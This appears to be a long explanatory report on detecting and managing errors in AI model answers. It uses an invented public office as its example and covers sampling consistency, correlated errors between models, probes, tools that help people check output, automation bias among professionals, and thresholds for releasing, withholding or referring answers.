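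At the invented office, the documents can also make the samples agree on a wrong answer. If all ten samples read the same outdated page, all ten will probably give the old fee. Of the 400 daily errors, 120 come from outdated pages and 40 are wrong links beside an answer, which a comparison of meanings does not examine. Sampling can therefore catch at most 240 errors, and only where the assistant's answers vary.

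### Asking a different model

A second model may have learned a fact that the first one lacks. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) argues that methods based on a single model's consistency already perform nearly as well as they can, and shows that adding a second model's answers improves detection. Tan and colleagues help explain why, finding that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

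Other studies found more overlap. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 science questions they both got wrong, compared with about 5 expected from their general preferences among the options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could be chance. These results are compatible with the 9.6% because Ding counted only questions that both models had missed and that had only three wrong options, whereas Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors on open questions, many of which the other model could answer.

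Newer models also share errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on wrong statements more often than chance would predict. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), shared errors are more common between models from the same company and between larger models, and using several models is not a complete solution.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between models' forecasting errors, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those levels, ten runs of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2.

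Money for detecting errors is probably better spent on answers from a second company's model than on many more samples from the first model. Agreement between the two models is still weak evidence that an answer is correct if both drew on the same outdated page.

### Long answers

Two long answers to the same question can differ in what they cover without disagreeing about any fact, as when one biography describes a person's family first and another their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The claim's score was the entropy of the answers, averaged over its questions. These scores identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

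However, one error in a long answer can lead to others. Once a model has named the wrong university for a person, it may add a matching degree and professor, and it may be quite consistent about these because they fit what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the one that started the run. There were also nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims (10,900 compared with 2,858).

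A detector with one fixed threshold will therefore tend to miss the later errors. The system can instead discard everything from the first flagged sentence onward and write it again, rather than deleting only that sentence and keeping the details that the model built on it. Short answers avoid much of the problem, and an office that answers enquiries about fees and deadlines rarely needs long ones.

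### Cost, delay and cheaper signals

Sampling *n* answers takes roughly *n* times as much compute as generating one, not counting the compute needed to compare them. For the invented office, generating ten samples on top of each displayed answer would raise the daily total from 10,000 answers to 110,000. Sorting ten answers by meaning takes another nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Checking claims separately takes 60 extra short answers for an answer with ten claims, if there are two questions per claim and three new answers per question.

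The delay does not have to grow as fast, because the software can request all the samples at once. But the resident has to wait for the slowest sample and for the comparison, and the assistant cannot display its answer word by word as it writes.

Fewer samples may be enough. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human judgements of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The software can also stop sampling once the answers clearly agree. In Ding's simulation, this cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without making the majority answer less accurate. The office could reduce sampling further by limiting it to subjects where its tests found many errors, such as benefits rules.

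Another approach takes less computation because it estimates uncertainty from a single answer, by measuring how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. Villani and colleagues propose a method that combines the average spread over the answer with the spread at the most uncertain word, and compares both with typical values. Its average score on GPT-4o-mini was 0.68, but the average spread alone, used in earlier work, scored 0.67, so a very simple calculation provides most of the benefit. Both methods need word probabilities, which some providers withhold, and the new method becomes less reliable for answers shorter than about ten tokens (words or parts of words), such as "£60 a year".

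Using probabilities from a substitute model is a poor way around this. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the result reflects the substitute's uncertainty about the text, not that of the model that wrote it. In practice, Manakul and colleagues found that scores from an open LLaMA model matched human judgements much less well than GPT-3's own probabilities did.

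Researchers have also trained probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict semantic entropy without drawing the samples, and others for long answers. Skipping the samples reduces accuracy. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, a probe that predicts semantic entropy scored 0.72 on trivia with Llama 3.2 3B, while the full sampling method scored 0.88. The gap was smaller on medical questions, where the probe scored 0.63 and the full method 0.69.

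Probes detect self-consistent errors much better than sampling does. Tan and colleagues trained probes on answers already marked right or wrong and got an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for semantic entropy. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when they were trained on a different set of questions from the one used to test them, so a deployer would need marked answers to the kinds of questions it receives.

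A deployer can only run such a probe with access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent out models over the internet usually do not provide. The developer could run the probe and pass on the score. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that deployers could also manage without the developer's help. They ran the first model's answers through a second, open model and trained a probe on the second model's activity. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen itself. This method requires only the text of the answers, a large open model to process them, and enough marked examples. The invented office has 1,200 marked answers from testing its categories, but only 132 are wrong, so it would probably have to mark many more before it could train a probe and test it on fresh enquiries.

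## Tools that help people check AI output

After a detector flags a doubtful answer, somebody still has to work out whether it is wrong and what to do about it. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term co-audit for software that helps with this. The paper describes work with a language model as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, the model responds, and the user systematically reviews, or audits, the response. Co-audit tools help with the review, while prompting tools help the user write the request, for example by automatically adding details of a table to a request for code that will process it.

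A user who audits a response may be satisfied with it, find a mistake in it, or discover that the request itself was wrong. For example, a clerk who asks for the average household income may see that a few very rich households distort it, and realise that the report needs the median.

### Ten principles and two spreadsheet tools

The paper proposes ten design principles, drawn from a one-day workshop at Microsoft and later discussions, but does not test them.

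| Principle | Example in the paper |
|---|---|
| Don't rely only on the model to check itself | A lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had made up were real. It replied that they were, and a judge fined the lawyer. |
| Cite reliable sources | Chat assistants that link to web pages |
| Teach users to write effective prompts | A tool that translates generated code back into plain instructions |
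| Use visuals as well as text | ConceptEVA, which displays the main concepts behind a summary |
| Have the user choose between options | LEAP, a programming tool that previews several pieces of code |
| Direct attention to the likeliest errors | A search tool that colours figures according to the model's confidence |
| Link parts of the output to the prompt or source | nl2spec, which matches parts of a logical formula to the words they translate |
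| Involve a second person | One person requests the output and another helps check it |
| Reuse tools made for checking human work | FxD, a debugger for spreadsheet formulas |
| Make checking worth the user's time over a week | A similar proposal for tools that prove software correct |

Microsoft researchers built two co-audit tools for spreadsheets. One uses a technique called grounded abstraction matching. When a user asks for average monthly sales, the model writes code, and the tool translates the code back into an instruction such as "Column sales divided by 12". A user whose column contains quarterly totals can see without reading any code that this is wrong, and edit the instruction.

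The other tool, ColDeco, splits a calculation into intermediate columns, each with a plain description. It also groups the rows by how the calculation behaved, so the user can inspect a few rows from each group instead of the whole table. In the paper's example, a formula builds initials from people's first, middle and last names, and ColDeco separates the rows where the formula worked from those where it wrongly returned a missing value.

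### Checking a summary

Suppose a clerk at the invented office has to update a guidance page after a 12-page change to the rules for a heating discount. The clerk asks a model to summarise the change and opens the summary in a co-audit tool. The tool compares each sentence with the document, colours contradictions red and statements it cannot find there yellow, and shows the closest passage when the clerk clicks on a sentence.

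| Sentence in the summary (invented) | Mark | What the clerk opens | What the clerk decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Households with an income below £24,000 qualify." | Red | Page 3, which gives £21,000 | Correct the figure |
| "Bank statements count as proof of income." | Yellow | A passage about payslips, then an appendix that lists bank statements | Keep the sentence |
| "The office will write to everyone affected." | Yellow | A passage about a public notice, then a search for "letter", which finds nothing | Delete the sentence |
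| "Claims open on 1 May." | None | Page 5, which adds that claims close 28 days later | Add the deadline |

The last sentence is true and the document supports it, so the tool did not mark it. The clerk noticed the missing deadline only by opening the source for an unmarked sentence.

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a tool that can mark a single wrong word in AI output and link it to the relevant passage in the source. In its example, a summary refers to employers with "twenty or more employees", but the source has "four to fifteen". The software hides words in the summary and has a model predict them from the source alone. If a word is hard to predict, the source probably doesn't support it.

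### Highlights, sources, samples and explanations

Highlighting text that may be wrong saves readers from searching a whole answer for errors. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer questions about fictional company documents using AI responses, some of which contained planted errors. Participants could open the documents, and each used four versions of the display.

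| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspected errors | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradictions and unsupported statements | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with written explanations | 86.9% |

Participants did better with each of the three highlighted versions than with no highlighting, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. They took about 11% longer with separate colours than with one colour. They tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, including the one with explanations, even though the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose between these designs.

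The detector in this experiment was unusually accurate. It flagged all 104 sentences labelled as errors and only 19 of the 501 correct ones, perhaps because GPT-5 both wrote the material and checked it. When the researchers reversed the labels on ten further responses, participants answered 78.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.0% for ten responses with the original labels. The two sets used different questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

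Detectors can also mark the wrong words. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector's marks overlapped with 75% of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as errors. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the misses as labelling mistakes, which leaves about 9% of the passages as real misses. Marks that were too short left out an average of 31 words, so a reader who checked only the marked words could still miss the error.

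A tool that marks doubtful passages may mark more of them in a long answer than anyone has time to check. Microsoft Research's *Abstracts* (2023), an interview with two of the editors of the co-audit paper, warns that users start to ignore a tool that flags too much. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the doubtful passages and suggests what to do about each. In a study with 18 people, it made checking more efficient and less tiring than a display of confidence cues did.

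Showing sources beside the output lets people check a claim against them. This is the best choice where a good source exists, as with the office's fees, but it only helps people who read the sources. Showing where sampled answers disagree requires no source, but it doesn't show which answer is right or reveal errors that every sample repeats.

Explanations of how a result was calculated are useful in spreadsheets, where a number reveals little about the formula behind it. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built PISTA, an Excel assistant that pauses whenever it changes data or a calculation. It shows the formula and the affected cells, and the user can correct that step without starting again. In a test with 16 people, users found 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with an ordinary assistant. They also explained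 PISTA's work in more detail. But they completed about the same share of the work correctly (53% with PISTA and 50% with the ordinary assistant), and one participant felt less need to check thoroughly because PISTA seemed more trustworthy.

### How sources and explanations affect reliance

A good checking aid should make people reject more wrong answers without making them reject right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a supposed AI system that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation (supporting details), links to sources, both or neither.

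The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results. They show how many questions people would get right if the AI were right 50% or 96% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment.

| Display | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | Overall, AI 50% right | Overall, AI 96% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 65.4% |
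| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 75.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 71.7% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 77.6% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources alone gave the best overall result when the AI was wrong half the time, but adding explanations would have been better for a system as accurate as the one in the invented office. An office that worries more about people accepting harmful errors than about them rejecting right answers might still prefer sources alone. The figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, and people may treat a more accurate system differently.

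Sources helped less than they could have because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. People who opened a source were also right more often when the AI was right (81.7% compared with 74.8%), so checking did not seem to make them distrust correct answers. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because people chose whether to open a source, and those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway.

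People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations were contradictory (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). One wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. A tool that highlighted such contradictions might lower acceptance further, since people still accepted most of the answers that contained them.

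### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept output because a machine produced it, and to discount evidence against it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice or to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that researchers often measure the first kind of error by counting how often people switch from a correct judgement to the machine's wrong one.

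Training does not remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

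Experience only partly protects people from being misled by incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

Citations can strengthen the bias in professionals who do read them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

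| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Trusting a supported answer was usually sensible, since the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a right one, though this finding is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the support themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer persuasive. Nobody saw the AI's answers without sources, so the study did not measure how much the sources added.

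One suggested remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but the physicians in the dermatology study committed first and still abandoned correct answers. People may also resist the extra work. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment in which users preferred less demanding systems even though they performed worse with them.

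A second opinion from other models has shown some benefit. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by models from three other companies or families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the score and the light together, so either could account for the gain. The result also does not show whether the lights made physicians doubt some of the good recommendations.

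The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning improved diagnoses most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Experts may have more chances to notice a mistake in step-by-step reasoning than laypeople have in the supporting details that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested.

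These experiments may overstate automation bias in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because they had more reason to check the AI's output. The physicians in the recent trials did familiar kinds of work, but no real patient depended on their answers.

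### When readers take unmarked text as verified

When a tool highlights uncertain passages, readers may assume that it has verified the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes such a tool, warns of this, especially for errors that a model repeats confidently. Readers may also read too much into a positive mark. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), the researchers told participants that green highlighting meant that Google had found content "likely similar to the statement". A false statement could therefore be highlighted green because it matched an outdated page.

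As an invented example, suppose a clerk finds 40% of errors without a tool. With the tool, the clerk checks only the marked passages and finds 80% of the errors in them. If the tool marks 75% of all errors, the clerk finds 60% of them. If it marks only 45%, the clerk finds 36%, fewer than without the tool. The weaker tool would still help if the clerk kept checking unmarked text as carefully as before, so the display should distinguish text the software has compared with a source from text it has not checked.

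Omissions are harder to display because there is no text to highlight. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. Its own tool learns from clinicians' summaries which details they usually include. It then picks out the most important sentences in a patient's record and lists those that the AI summary does not cover. In the heating discount example, such a tool could have shown the clerk the 28-day deadline.

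### Whether checking saves time

The main objection to co-audit is that careful checking can take longer than doing the work by hand. A participant in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of data analysis with AI, described the burden of "always having to double-check and read every line". *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took more time. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people who opened a source spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who did not.

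Tools should make checking easier than redoing the work. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking was easy compared with doing the task alone. Extra work also made people less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions in an experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Suppose the clerk needs 40 minutes to read the 12-page document and summarise it by hand. Requesting an AI summary takes two minutes, reading the whole document to check it takes 30, and corrections take five, so the clerk saves only three minutes. If a co-audit tool shows the relevant passage for each sentence and reduces the checking to eight minutes, the clerk saves 25. But some of that time is saved by no longer reading the whole document, which is how the clerk would have noticed information missing from the summary.

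Gordon and colleagues propose judging the value of checking over a week because many individual checks will find nothing. If one output in 25 is wrong and each check takes two minutes, a clerk spends 50 minutes on checks for each error in the outputs. Spending that long is reasonable if it prevents someone from being wrongly refused a benefit, but probably not if it only corrects a typing error in an internal note.

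Some work still takes a lot of effort to check, whichever of these tools people use. People who know little about a subject may not recognise a wrong answer even when the software shows them how the model produced it. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), a spreadsheet assistant, participants did little testing and accepted formulas in which evaluators later found errors. The experiments on highlights, sources and PISTA compared ways of presenting AI output but had no group that did the same work by hand, so they do not show that checking with these tools saves time overall.

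The office could test the tool by planting errors in a set of summaries and having one group of clerks check them with the tool, a second group check them without it, and a third write summaries from scratch. It should record the time taken, the errors that remain and the correct statements that clerks wrongly change.

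## Deciding when to answer, withhold or refer to a person

Clerks cannot check 10,000 answers a day, however good their tools are. The invented office has to decide which answers the assistant may release, which it should withhold, and which a clerk should check first. A detector, such as a comparison of several answers or a check against the source, can score how likely each answer is to be wrong, but the office has to choose the score at which it withholds an answer or sends it to a clerk.

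### The trade-off between coverage and error

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers instead of withholding or referring them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) pairs it with selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. If a system gives *C* right answers and *E* wrong ones to *N* questions, then

coverage = (*C* + *E*)/*N* and selective risk = *E*/(*C* + *E*)

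*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* traces the underlying idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case, given the penalties for errors and rejections.

Moving a detector's threshold changes both numbers, and plotting them for every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. The table shows four points on an invented curve for the office, assuming it withholds every flagged answer. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it doesn't flag.

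| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Withheld | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 400 | 4.0% |
| Lenient | 50% | 99% | 296 | 97% | 200 | 2.1% |
| Middle | 80% | 95% | 800 | 92% | 80 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 95% | 70% | 3,260 | 67% | 20 | 0.3% |

As the threshold gets stricter, removing each additional error loses more right answers. The lenient threshold loses one right answer for every two errors it removes. Moving from lenient to middle loses about three right answers for each additional error removed, and moving from middle to strict loses 40.

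A better detector lowers the error curve at every level of coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two confidence scores for the small model Qwen-7B on a set of science questions, one based on the average probability of the answer's words and the other on the model's check of its own answer. When the model answered 80% of the questions, self-checking reduced the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. With errors limited to 10%, the share of questions it could answer rose from under 1% to 46%. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so an office needs a curve for its own enquiries.

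A system can answer fewer questions and still give more correct answers. In tests of *MuninAI*, one model's coverage (the share of questions it attempted) fell from 84% to 63%, while its error rate on attempted questions fell from 51.8% to 10.4%. The share of all questions answered correctly rose from about 41% to 56%, so the system must have improved some answers as well as withholding others.

### Thresholds with a stated limit on error

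Conformal methods use a labelled test set to choose a threshold that keeps errors on future questions below a stated limit. An early version for language models, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), scored each answer by its similarity to other samples. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses a technique called conformal risk control, which the office could apply as follows:

1. Draw 999 recent enquiries at random, have the assistant answer them, and have clerks mark the answers.
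2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would have released.
3. Choose the most lenient threshold for which (wrong answers released + 1)/(999 + 1) is no more than the limit.

With a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers, because the calculation adds 1 to the count in case the next answer is also wrong.

The resulting limit is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Under a 1% limit, a system that answers only half the questions could be wrong in up to 2% of the answers it releases. *Pause and Reflect* acknowledges that a system could meet any such limit by withholding every answer.

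Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, instead set a lower limit on the share of released answers that are right. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

(share of right answers kept × share of all answers that are right)/(share released)

For the middle threshold above, this gives 0.95 × 0.96/0.92, or about 99%. The calculation treats the share of right answers in the test set as the true share, which is risky with a small set. A guarantee also cannot make up for a weak model or score. Across six sets of questions, the best method that Xu and colleagues tested released answers that were right only 75% of the time on average.

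Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the test questions and future questions are like cards from one shuffled pack. The office's earlier test of 1,200 questions does not meet this condition for its overall traffic, because it included 300 questions from each of four categories regardless of how common each category was. The office could instead use each category's 300 questions to set a separate threshold for that category. With a 1% limit, each threshold could let through at most two errors among those 300 questions. Separate thresholds also prevent errors from concentrating in one category. An overall limit of 1% allows 100 wrong answers a day, and all of them could be about whether a particular person qualifies for a benefit.

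The assumption can fail even if residents keep asking the same questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) notes that once the threshold is set, changing how the model runs can invalidate the guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims by the smaller Qwen3-4B. Factual accuracy sometimes fell below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods withstood the change, but they kept far fewer correct claims. The office should therefore set its thresholds again whenever its model, instructions or benefit rules change.

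### When a review is worth its cost

Referring an answer to a clerk is worthwhile when

chance of error × chance that review catches it × loss from an error > cost of review

Suppose a review costs $2, an error costs $100, and clerks catch 75% of the errors they review. The office should refer an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds 2/(0.75 × 100), or about 2.7%. The threshold falls to about 0.27% if an error costs $1,000 and rises to about 27% if it costs $10. If the office used one threshold for every subject, it would therefore waste reviews on trivial questions and release risky answers about benefits.

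Withholding the answer is a third option. Suppose getting no answer costs a resident $15 in time and inconvenience. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, with the lowest in bold.

| Chance that the answer is wrong | Release | Refer | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **$1.00** | $2.25 | $15 |
| 10% | $10.00 | **$4.50** | $15 |
| 40% | $40.00 | **$12.00** | $15 |
| 60% | $60.00 | $17.00 | **$15** |

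When an answer has more than a 52% chance of being wrong, withholding it is cheaper than referring it to a clerk, because clerks miss a quarter of the errors. At night, when no clerk is available, the office should withhold any answer with more than a 15% chance of being wrong.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. They train a second, simpler model to estimate the chance that each decision is right, and refer decisions that score below a threshold to human reviewers. Their formula for the threshold assumes that reviewers catch every error. In their experiments, a review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error, so by the formula it was worthwhile only when a decision had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The best threshold on held-out data was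 nearer 50%, which is a good reason to test a threshold and not rely on the formula alone.

Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the business a company would lose when customers left. A public office that used this method would greatly underestimate the cost of its errors, because a resident who misses a benefit usually cannot go elsewhere for it.

The burden of a review also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models this by letting the burden of a referral change with the state of the system. If a change in benefit rules brings a rush of enquiries, each extra referral delays everyone behind it. The office should then raise its referral threshold and send clerks the answers where a review is likely to prevent the greatest loss.

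### Combining a detector with reviewers

Suppose the office uses the middle threshold but refers flagged answers to clerks instead of withholding them. With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the detector flags 320 of the 400 wrong answers and 480 of the 9,600 right ones. Clerks review these 800 answers and correct 240 of the 320 wrong ones. They miss the other 80, and the detector misses another 80, so 160 wrong answers still reach residents, or 1.6% of the total.

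The reviews cost $1,600 a day and prevent $24,000 in losses. Without a detector, the average answer has a 4% chance of being wrong, so the rule would send all 10,000 to clerks. That would prevent $30,000 in losses but cost $20,000, so the net benefit would be smaller. The strict threshold would add 2,460 reviews to find 60 more errors. Only 2.4% of those extra answers would be wrong, just below the 2.7% that makes a review worthwhile.

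Withholding the same 800 answers would leave only 80 errors, but 480 residents would lose a right answer. Referral gives everyone an answer, though some have to wait for it. If clerks wrongly change 2% of the 480 right answers, they also add about ten errors.

### Layers that miss the same errors

These figures are reliable only if each layer works as well on the errors that reach it as it did in testing. Suppose 100 of the 320 flagged errors repeat an outdated guidance page, and the clerks approve all 100 because they check them against that page. If they catch 75% of the other 220, they correct 165 errors instead of 240, and 235 remain.

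The detector's 80% sensitivity is also optimistic. Repeated sampling and source checks together would catch at most about 280 of the 400 errors, or 70%, because both are likely to miss the 120 that come from outdated pages. To reach 80%, the office needs other evidence, such as the date each rule last changed.

A judge model can also approve an error because it shares the answering model's false belief. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both miss

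*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the office adds a second detector that also misses 20% of errors. If the detectors miss errors independently of each other, both will miss 4% of the 400 errors, or 16. If they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss the same 80, and the second detector will add only false alarms.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false claims. In one set of tests, which read the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. With those correlations, the office's two detectors would both miss about 39 and 33 errors, respectively. Using different families also helped little in the experiment. With one way of reading the activity, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came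 from different families. With another, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also propose a check that needs no marked answers. It gives two models a pair of statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "The deadline is before 1 April" and "The deadline is 1 April or later". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. If both accept only the false one, they also share an error, but the check doesn't detect it, so the result is a minimum for shared error rather than an estimate.

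Adding more judges soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

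Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated grader made errors in the same places, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. The office would gain more from a different source of information, such as a fee database that the finance department maintains.

### Matching measures to causes

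*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, written in January 2026 by two employees of the Canadian bank CIBC, groups measures by the likely cause of an error. It applies them to extracting information from documents such as loan applications and contracts.

| Likely cause | Example | Checks | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A wrong borrower name or made-up amount | Confidence scores, comparison of several answers | Adjust confidence scores, keep only answers on which several runs agree |
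| Context | An irrelevant answer to an ambiguous instruction | Compare each extracted item with a description of what it should contain | Rewrite the instruction, summarise long documents |
| Data | An outdated financial term or non-existent client number | Compare with other sources and databases | Retrieval, further training on verified examples |

After a fix, the system repeats the check that detected the problem. If the problem remains, the system sends the case to the next group of checks or to a person. Staff record which fixes worked so they can choose better ones later.

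Grouping measures this way discourages expensive fixes for the wrong problem. Retraining a model, for example, will not correct an outdated guidance page. But a warning sign rarely identifies its cause. Inconsistent answers may occur because the model lacks a fact or because two pages give different fees, and the framework's categories are meant as clues rather than firm diagnoses. Its case study lists benefits such as fewer hallucinations but gives no measurements, so it describes a plan without showing that the plan works.

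### Tests of measures alone and together

Few studies measure what each layer adds. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found that most studies described the effects of their measures without standard figures. Systems with human review were the most accurate, at 85% to 95%, but were hard to scale up.

Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, tested fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of the task) and retrieval-augmented generation, separately and together. They put 120 questions about recovery from surgery, including 20 about emergencies, to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

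| Version | Wrong answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 18 (15.0%) |
| Fine-tuning | 11 (9.2%) |
| Retrieval | 10 (8.3%) |
| Both | 4 (3.3%) |

If each measure removed the same share of errors whether or not the other was present, the combination would leave about six wrong answers. It left four, so there is no sign that the measures fixed only the same errors. With numbers this small, the differences between the three improved versions could be due to chance. Only the combination was significantly better than the original model. The comparison also favours the improved versions, because they had safety instructions that the original lacked, and the researchers had used the emergency questions while developing them.

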